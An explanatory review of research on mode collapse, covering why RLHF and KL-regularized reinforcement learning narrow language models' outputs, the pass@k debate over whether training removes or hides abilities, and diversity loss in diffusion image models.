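A writer called janus gave an early description of this problem in Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was much more certain of its answers than the base model, and janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, and the post's title no longer mentions RLHF. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and its answers collapsed more than those of models trained with RLHF.

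Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs from versions of one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, some fine-tuned only on example answers and others then trained further with RLHF. RLHF substantially reduced variety among outputs for the same input. It also made outputs for different inputs more alike, but less so and only on some measures.

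In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, sampling 50 answers per request at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, then measured the cosine similarity between vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 percent of the combinations of model and request. A looser sampler did not solve the problem, as 61 percent of the similarities were still above 0.8 with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2.

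Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Combining several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured pairs of that kind in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the range between models. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary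 don't explain all of the similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Another model, Claude Fable 5, labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 answers, or 80.5 percent. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor rather than several, the river's share was 85 percent and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

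Time produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics tested, so this example exaggerates the problem. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also compare time to a river more than to anything else. The counts show that current models concentrate on one idea for this request, but they don't show how much of that concentration came from post-training.

### The distribution that RLHF aims for

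In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. If training maximized only reward, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring answer, a problem that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution collapse. Most methods therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

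Let π(y) be the new probability of answer y, ref(y) its probability under the reference model, r(y) its reward and b the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ref(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. To find the best π, define a new distribution

g(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

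where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs gives r(y) = b log g(y) − b log ref(y) + b log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in ref and leaves

b log Z − b Σ π(y) log(π(y) / g(y)).

The first term is fixed. The second subtracts b times the divergence between π and g, so the objective is highest when π equals g. A perfectly trained model therefore gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/b), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

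### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters cause mode collapse because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They use an answer's probability under a base model to measure how typical it is, and assume that the reward is

r(y) = q(y) + a log ref(y),

where q is the answer's real quality and a is the strength of the bias. Since exp((a/b) log ref(y)) is the same as ref(y) raised to the power a/b, the optimal distribution becomes proportional to

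ref(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(q(y)/b).

The quality factor cancels out among equally good answers, so training raises their original probabilities to the power 1 + a/b. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, so the exponent is 5. If the reference model tells one of two equally good jokes 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, post-training raises the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The post-trained model then tells the first joke about 88 percent of the time and the second about 12 percent.

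To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but some of that preference may not be bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing may also be easier to predict. If so, part of the effect attributed to a should be counted in q instead.

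The estimate also can't go directly into the exponent, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of n tokens is 1 + a/(nb). With a at 0.57 and b at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the exponent is 3.3 for a five-token answer and 1.11 for a 100-token answer. A 60/40 split would become 79/21 for the short answers and 61/39 for the long ones. These figures assume that HelpSteer's ratings and the reward use the same scale. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size in real chat models is unknown.

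Collecting more preference ratings would not remove a bias that most raters share, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes.

### An objective with a narrow optimum

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself is enough to cause collapse, even with good data and perfect training. Under the optimal distribution, the odds between any two answers are

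(ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / b).

If two answers are equally likely at first and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a penalty strength of 0.01 makes the odds exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, in favor of the first. If they earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the original odds remain. The objective therefore magnifies small differences in reward and doesn't correct an existing imbalance between equally rewarded answers.

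A near-tie among raters can have the same effect. In a reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards usually represents the log of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. If 13 of 25 raters prefer the first answer and 12 the second, the difference is log(13/12), or 0.08. The table gives the resulting odds for several penalty strengths.

| Penalty strength b | Rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 | Raters split 13 to 12 | Equal rewards, 60/40 at first |
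|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 3,000 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

A stronger penalty keeps more variety but also more of the reference model's bad answers, and no single setting of b can make every pair of good answers equally likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a good answer with a reward of 0.75 starts out 6.7 times as likely as a better one with a reward of 1.0. The two become equally likely only when b is about 0.132. At 0.15 the lower-reward answer is still more likely, and at 0.01 the better one is about ten billion times as likely.

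*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It states that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because any answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but a user would probably never see an answer with a 1 in 22,000 chance of appearing.

Some researchers have blamed the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the new model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. GX-Chen and colleagues show that forward KL gives a different formula, b × ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and b at 0.01, the odds are about 20 to 1, which is still lopsided but much less so than the 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL.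 Equal rewards again leave the original odds unchanged.

### Correcting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It treats every answer whose reward reaches a chosen threshold as good, and picks the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely. It then replaces the reward of each good answer y with

r(z) + b × (log ref(z) − log ref(y)).

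Good answers that were less likely at first get larger bonuses. Suppose two correct answers have original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is 1, and b is 0.01. Raising the second answer's reward to 1.00405 is enough to give both answers the same optimal probability.

One test of MARA trained Qwen2.5-3B to choose randomly between 1 and 2, with the same reward for either number. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one number, mostly 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs ended with a nearly even split.

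The results were weaker on open-ended requests. With forward KL, MARA raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.0 in the original Qwen3-1.7B to 4.6, compared with 3.9 or 4.0 for two standard methods. But the uncertainty on each figure is about 0.25, and a measure of variety in meaning did not improve. One possible reason is that MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas. If the river metaphor has ten good wordings and the glacier metaphor has two, a model that gives each wording the same probability will still produce the river metaphor five times as often.

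*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective and describes the KL penalty as only opposing the pressure to collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that rare answers get a larger boost. Without a KL penalty, the target of training is then to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward. If there were only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, their target probabilities would be about 53% and 47%.

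### Entropy falls early in reinforcement learning

Variety can disappear long before training reaches the optimum. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check, and tracked the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. On average, 73 percent of the total fall in entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, along with 76 percent of the gain in accuracy.

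Their explanation is that training mostly reinforces answers the model already favors, which lowers entropy. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. If the first is correct, a training step might raise its probability to 0.85, and entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.61 bits. If the second is correct, a step of the same size lowers the first to 0.74, and entropy rises to 0.83 bits. A model that is more often right when it is confident will mostly take steps that lower entropy. Cui and colleagues found this pattern throughout training, most strongly at the start.

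Cui and colleagues fitted the formula R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 15 percent of training predicted final accuracy to within about two percentage points. They warn that the formula may not be universal, since others have seen different patterns with other models and training data.

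*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) later identified three factors that change how fast entropy falls: the variety of the training data, the number of updates on old samples, and the clipping threshold, which limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. Clipping can hold back rare tokens more than common ones. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

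Cui and colleagues slowed the fall in entropy by restraining updates to the few tokens that contributed most to it. According to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the training program verl, their best method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B from 45.8 to 52.2, while loosening the upper clipping limit raised it only to 47.2. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change is distorted and that their remedy can over-penalise tokens useful for exploration.

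Controlling entropy remains a practical problem for people who train agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, after which it stopped exploring. In a later version, entropy exploded instead.

However, a model can have low token entropy without mode collapse. If it chose evenly among 88 constellations with one token and then wrote 99 predictable tokens, its entropy would average only 0.065 bits per token, yet its answers would be as varied as possible. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured both kinds of variety and found that supervised and reward-based training affected them differently. The entropy results are therefore strong evidence about exploration in mathematics and programming but weaker evidence about jokes and metaphors.

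### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts based on raters and on the objective are compatible, because the optimal distribution depends on the reward, and the reward can include the raters' bias. Zhang and colleagues explain why the most typical answers would get higher rewards, and GX-Chen and colleagues explain why even a slightly higher reward can be enough for an answer to dominate. The two accounts conflict only if either is meant as the whole explanation. Unbiased raters would not prevent collapse, because the objective would still magnify small differences in reward. Collapse can also happen without raters, as it did in the experiment with 1 and 2 and in Cui and colleagues' training runs.

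The objective and the training dynamics can make different predictions. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.6, another with 0.3 and a wrong answer with 0.1, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. At the optimum, the two correct answers keep their original odds of 2 to 1. But in the simplest update that Cui and colleagues analyse, the logit of each answer changes by

learning rate × its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

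The average reward is 0.9. With a learning rate of 1, the logits of the correct answers rise by 0.06 and 0.03, so the odds between them grow to 2.06 to 1. The gap keeps growing as long as the model makes mistakes. Another type of update, natural policy gradient, does not multiply by the answer's own probability, so the odds would stay at 2 to 1.

This helps explain the experiment with 1 and 2. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's odds, but nearly every run ended with a single number. Most of those runs settled on 1, which suggests that a few settled on 2, even though no penalty strength would make 2 the more likely answer at the optimum. Training probably reinforced whichever number happened to lead early.

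Cui and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero in their main runs. Without the penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same expected reward, so the update rule and chance, rather than the objective, determine which mixture the model ends up with. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) changed the update rule so that a fixed reward could move the model only a fixed distance from its starting point. Their model did not collapse, though it was unclear whether training would settle on a stable result.

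None of the three accounts explains collapse that occurs before reinforcement learning or preference training begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, all trained from the same base model. The versions that learned to reason step by step lost most of their variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning, when they imitated the reasoning of two teacher models. But supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce a model's variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can also end up more varied than their target, depending on the model and the data.

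Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data. A shared base model strengthens their comparison, but the versions they compare differ in more than their training data. The ordinary chat versions started from a reasoning version that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and the two groups then trained on different examples and preference pairs.

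The cleanest experiments change one thing at a time. In the test with 1 and 2, GX-Chen and colleagues changed only the reward and largely restored variety, so changing the objective can be enough to restore most of it. Cui and colleagues changed only how strongly certain tokens were updated, and entropy stayed higher with the same rewards. For raters, Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in existing ratings and calculated its effect, so that evidence lacks a test of this kind. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one on the original preference pairs and one on pairs balanced so that preferred and rejected answers are equally typical. With the same penalty and update rule in both runs, the difference in variety would show how much the raters contribute.

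### When narrowing is wanted

Narrowing can help when a question has one correct answer. If a base model names the right capital city 60 percent of the time and a wrong one 40 percent, an exponent of 5 raises its accuracy to 88 percent. If the percentages are reversed, the same exponent lowers its accuracy from 40 to 12 percent. Rewarding correct answers avoids this risk because it can make the correct answer the more likely one.

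Some of the fall in entropy that Cui and colleagues measured is of this useful kind, since a model that learns to solve a problem should stop giving wrong answers. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made models better at unfamiliar tasks than supervised fine-tuning did, though it also made their outputs less varied.

Other tasks need unpredictable answers. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can exploit any player who favours one move. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models* (2025) found that base models did better than post-trained ones at such games, choosing random numbers and writing poetry.

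Narrowing can also hide a model's uncertainty on factual questions. When a model gives the right answer in 60 of 100 samples, the other 40 give the user a reason to check. After heavy narrowing, the model may give the same answer all 100 times, whether or not it is right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that confidence matched accuracy least well in the models whose entropy fell furthest.

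## Whether training has removed the missing variety or only hidden it

A chat model that always tells the same coffee joke may have lost the others, or it may still tell them if prompted differently. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* supports the view that training removes variety. In tests on book reviews and computer programs, changing the sampler or the prompt was not enough to restore it. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* argues instead that unconventional ideas remain in the model, far from its most likely answers, and that a different decoding method can reach them.

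Strictly speaking, training cannot remove variety, because every possible text keeps some probability unless sampling is truncated. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask in *The Invisible Leash* whether a solution is likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. If a model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only about a 10 percent chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts.

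### Pass@k

Problems with checkable answers make the dispute measurable. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Since s is unknown, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to pick three attempts include no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

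Suppose a reliable model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while an erratic model solves each problem one time in ten. With one attempt per problem, the reliable model solves 50 percent and the erratic model 10 percent. The erratic model takes the lead at seven attempts, and at 64 it solves 99.9 percent, while the reliable model still solves 50 percent.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

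Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

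In a separate training run, the success rate for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On AIME 2024, nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve.

Yue and colleagues also raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k, so narrow sampling explains only part of the gap.

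By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger reasoning model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, one to imitate written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem on Minerva, the original model solved 63 percent, the imitation version 67 percent, and the reinforcement learning version 55 percent.

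### The objection about lucky guesses

When k is large, a model can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct.

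Their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with its reinforcement-trained version on ordinary pass@k. On the stricter count, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025, but its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it showed no improvement on Minerva. Another language model judged each solution's reasoning several times, and the team checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

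Wen and colleagues also explain how training can improve reasoning even when nobody checks it. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 percent of the time, and that 30 percent of attempts reason correctly. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The average for correct reasoning is 0.49 above that and the average for flawed reasoning is 0.21 below it, so training favours correct reasoning. But this would happen even if the base model could already produce all of the correct reasoning, so the argument doesn't show that training creates new ability.

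Guessing can't explain the whole reversal either. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports a similar result from a random sample of outputs. Base models also overtook trained ones on programming problems, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test.

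The prompt format can also exaggerate the benefit of training. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. With it switched off, reinforcement learning greatly increased the number of problems solved with correct reasoning at large k. Most of this gain disappeared when the original model could use its normal reasoning format with the same 16,000-token limit. Qwen2.5-32B has no such switch, so this result does not directly overturn Wen and colleagues' finding.

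### Longer training

Another reply is that earlier studies trained models on too few subject areas and for too few steps for new strategies to emerge. The ProRL paper makes this argument and reports that longer reinforcement learning, on many kinds of task, does extend what a model can solve.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests how both sides could be right. It uses the simple update rule that Cui and colleagues analysed, in which an approach's update is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose that a common approach has a probability of 0.5 and works 60 percent of the time, a rare one has a probability of 0.01 and works 90 percent of the time, and the average success rate is 40 percent. The common approach gets an update of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the rare one gets only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Once the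 common approach dominates, the average is close to 60 percent and the common approach's update is close to zero. The rare approach can then become more probable, provided that the model still samples it.

Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, checked this on individual questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed every attempt at 175 that the base model had solved. Chance accounts for some changes in both directions, because a rare success can appear in one set of samples and not another, but chance alone would not produce so many more losses than gains.

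The effect depended on the task. The table shows results for the first ProRL model.

| Task | One attempt, base and ProRL | Many attempts, base and ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12%, 96% | 100%, 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Counting legs | 4%, 28% | 40%, 30% (1,024 attempts) |

On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring problem, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Prolonged training can therefore extend a model's range on some tasks while reducing it overall.

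ProRL's gains also level off. *BroRL* (2025) reports that after about 3,000 steps, further training left the model's average mathematics score almost unchanged, at 62.08 and then 62.02. Training with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16 raised it to 62.85. The gain is small, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 1.6 percent chance of appearing in 16 attempts and a 40 percent chance in 512.

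### The dispute in late 2026

Recent results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and that training aimed at rare successes can do more. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. It counted a problem as newly solved if the original model had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. After subtracting problems lost by the same standard, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to any test score. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit and making fewer mistakes.

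Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. Only five remained in that group after further sampling or a close reading of the solutions, and two of those were solved by ProRL. For many of the others, the original model found the answer when given more attempts.

*What Broke & Why* reports the familiar pattern in Qwen3-14B, where training raised the single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be a single problem, so it is weak evidence of a loss.

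Other work from 2026 challenges using an overall pass@k score to settle the matter. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve and found that some became solvable during ordinary training. The overall score can still fall if the model also loses the ability to solve other problems. Restricting updates to problems that went unsolved in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while updates on easier problems could lower it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also extended the range of problems a model could solve by concentrating training on those at the edge of its ability.

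The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

These results are consistent with a limit that *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured in a controlled setting. A model learned a new action only after training had included enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. Training can therefore extend a model beyond the base model's range, but it can't directly reward a solution that never appears during training.

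### Asking for several answers at once

Pass@k repeats the same request, so a low score doesn't show whether a different request would bring the lost answers back. *Verbalized Sampling* tests this by asking a model for several answers and a probability for each, such as five coffee jokes. The idea is that a post-trained model still gives its most typical response, but for this request that response is a varied list.

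In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, with variety measured as one minus the average similarity between answers. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
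| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that also asking for probabilities could be a disadvantage. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities in 100 answers when asked to list them all, and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 percent.

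An AI judge rated the poems about as highly as those from other prompts, but across the writing tasks both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Asking the model to think first, or to produce the lists over several turns, avoided this drop and improved quality in larger models.

Larger models also gained more variety. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as their smaller versions, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This compares only two pairs of models from 2025, so it is limited evidence of a general trend.

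The most direct evidence about recovery comes from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The base model's poems had a variety score of 45.4 percent. After preference training, poems requested one at a time scored 10.8 percent, or 24 percent of the base model's score. Poems produced with verbalized sampling scored about 30 percent, or 67 percent of the base model's score.

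### Stored or composed anew

The Tulu result shows that a large amount of variety is still available, but not that the original poems or ideas have returned. The score measures how much answers differ from one another, so a model could recover two thirds of the original variety with entirely new material. A model writing a list can also use its earlier answers to avoid repeating itself, which it can't do when it answers separate requests.

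A test using the names of US states gives better evidence that the variety is still stored. When asked for one state at a time, models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the average probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public text collection (KL divergence 0.12). There is no reason to expect this match from a model that merely varies its answers. But a model could have learned that people write about California more often than Wyoming without keeping its earlier tendency to name states in those proportions.

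*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) draws a similar distinction, concluding that single requests reveal what a model would pick, while its stated distribution reveals what it considers likely. When asked repeatedly for one travel destination, a model gave nearly the same answer each time. When asked for a distribution over destinations, it listed 34 or 35, with an entropy of about 4 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 16.

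Token probabilities suggest that some solutions are hard for the trained model to reach but partly preserved. Wu and colleagues took AIME 2024 problems that ProRL could no longer solve and measured how well it predicted reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity rose from 1.70 in the base model to 2.12 in ProRL. At those averages, a 100-token passage is about four billion times less likely under ProRL. But ProRL still gives each token an average probability of nearly one half, given the tokens before it. Giving it the first steps might therefore let it complete a solution that it would miss in thousands of unaided attempts.

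Whether the model stored its answers or made them up matters little to someone who wants five different jokes, but it matters more for reinforcement learning, which needs variety across separate attempts. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different valid answers on demand and reports that this preserves variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

To settle the question, researchers could add made-up folk tales and arbitrary puzzle rules, which a model could not plausibly invent, to the pretraining text of one of two otherwise identical models. After checking that this first model produced the planted items, they would give both models the same post-training until the items no longer appeared in thousands of ordinary samples. They would then try verbalized sampling, higher temperatures and short hints. If only the first model produced the planted items,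 post-training had hidden them. If its answers became varied again but never included those items, the model was composing new answers.

A failed search would not prove that the items were gone, because another prompt might still elicit them. Researchers could then briefly retrain both models on half of the planted items and test both models on the other half. If the first model recovered items from the second half and the second model did not, traces of those items had survived post-training.

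## Where variety is lost in diffusion models of images, text and video

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random noise into images, while another, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator only has to fool the discriminator, so it can succeed with a few convincing kinds of image. After training on photographs of ten animals, it might produce only cats. *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse mainly to a discriminator that dominates the training. Some remedies give the discriminator several images at once, so that it can reject a batch of near-identical cats even if each one looks real.

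Diffusion models, now the dominant way of generating images, capture more of the variety in their training data, but they too can return almost the same picture each time someone repeats a prompt. As with chat models, the missing variety may be gone or only hard to reach. This is easier to test in image models, because researchers can change one step of the process and leave the rest alone. They have traced the loss to the network, guidance, the sampler and distillation.

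### How a diffusion model makes an image

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix images with random noise:

x = αx₀ + σε,

where x₀ is the image, ε is the noise, and α² + σ² = 1. A network learns to estimate the image, or equivalently the noise, from the mixture. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, where α is 0. At each step the network estimates the finished image, which gives the direction towards more probable data, and the sampler removes a little noise by moving that way. Ordinary models take roughly 20 to 100 steps.

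Suppose the only two images are the numbers −1 and +1, and both are equally common. The best estimate of the image is then

tanh(αx / σ²).

Early in sampling, when α is 0.1, a mixture x of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.05, close to the average of the two images. Later, when α is 0.8, the same x gives 0.80. The early pull towards either image is weak, but it largely determines which one emerges. If the sampler adds no further randomness, every positive start leads to +1 and every negative start to −1. In a real picture, the early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail, so an error in the early steps can reduce variety more than one near the end.

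### A network that does not fit the data

A diffusion model can lose variety even without guidance or changes that speed it up. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, calculated what a very small network learns. Its few hidden units learn the main ways the data vary. Its skip connection adds the input, multiplied by a number b, to the output and controls how widely samples spread.

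The same b has to serve every direction in which the data can vary. If training mixes image and noise in equal parts, b eventually settles at

b = 2Λ / (1 + Λ),

where Λ is the average variance over all directions. Images vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most, so Λ is small. Suppose there are 100 directions, one with a variance of 4 and the rest with a variance of 0.01. Λ is then 0.05 and b is about 0.1. For the wide direction alone, the best value would be 1.6, so the skip connection supplies far too little spread there.

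The team tested this on artificial data that varied in the same way as a set of handwritten sevens. The model's samples varied markedly less than the data. A second model trained on those samples produced output that varied even less and had no meaningful structure, so mode collapse in one model had led to model collapse across generations.

In another test, on data with two clusters, the same kind of network learned both. The loss of variety therefore depends on how well the network suits the data. Real image models use much larger and more flexible networks, and the calculation doesn't show how much variety they lose this way. As one remedy, the team suggests fixing b at a large enough value instead of training it.

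### Guidance

Guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, at the cost of variety. At every step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler combines the two directions:

guided direction = γ × (direction with the prompt) + (1 − γ) × (direction without it).

At a guidance scale of γ = 1, the prompt has its ordinary effect. At γ = 4, the sampler multiplies the direction with the prompt by four and subtracts three times the direction without it, which exaggerates whatever the prompt changes.

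A common rule of thumb says that guidance produces each image x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × p(prompt | x)^γ,

where p(x) is the image's probability without a prompt and p(prompt | x) is the chance that the prompt fits it. Suppose two kinds of image are equally common without a prompt, and fit it with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. At γ = 1 they make up 60 and 40 percent of the output. At γ = 4 their weights are 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and 0.6⁴ = 0.130, so their shares become 83.5 and 16.5 percent. At γ = 12 the split would be about 99 to 1. By this rule, guidance sharpens a distribution much as a low temperature does in a language model.

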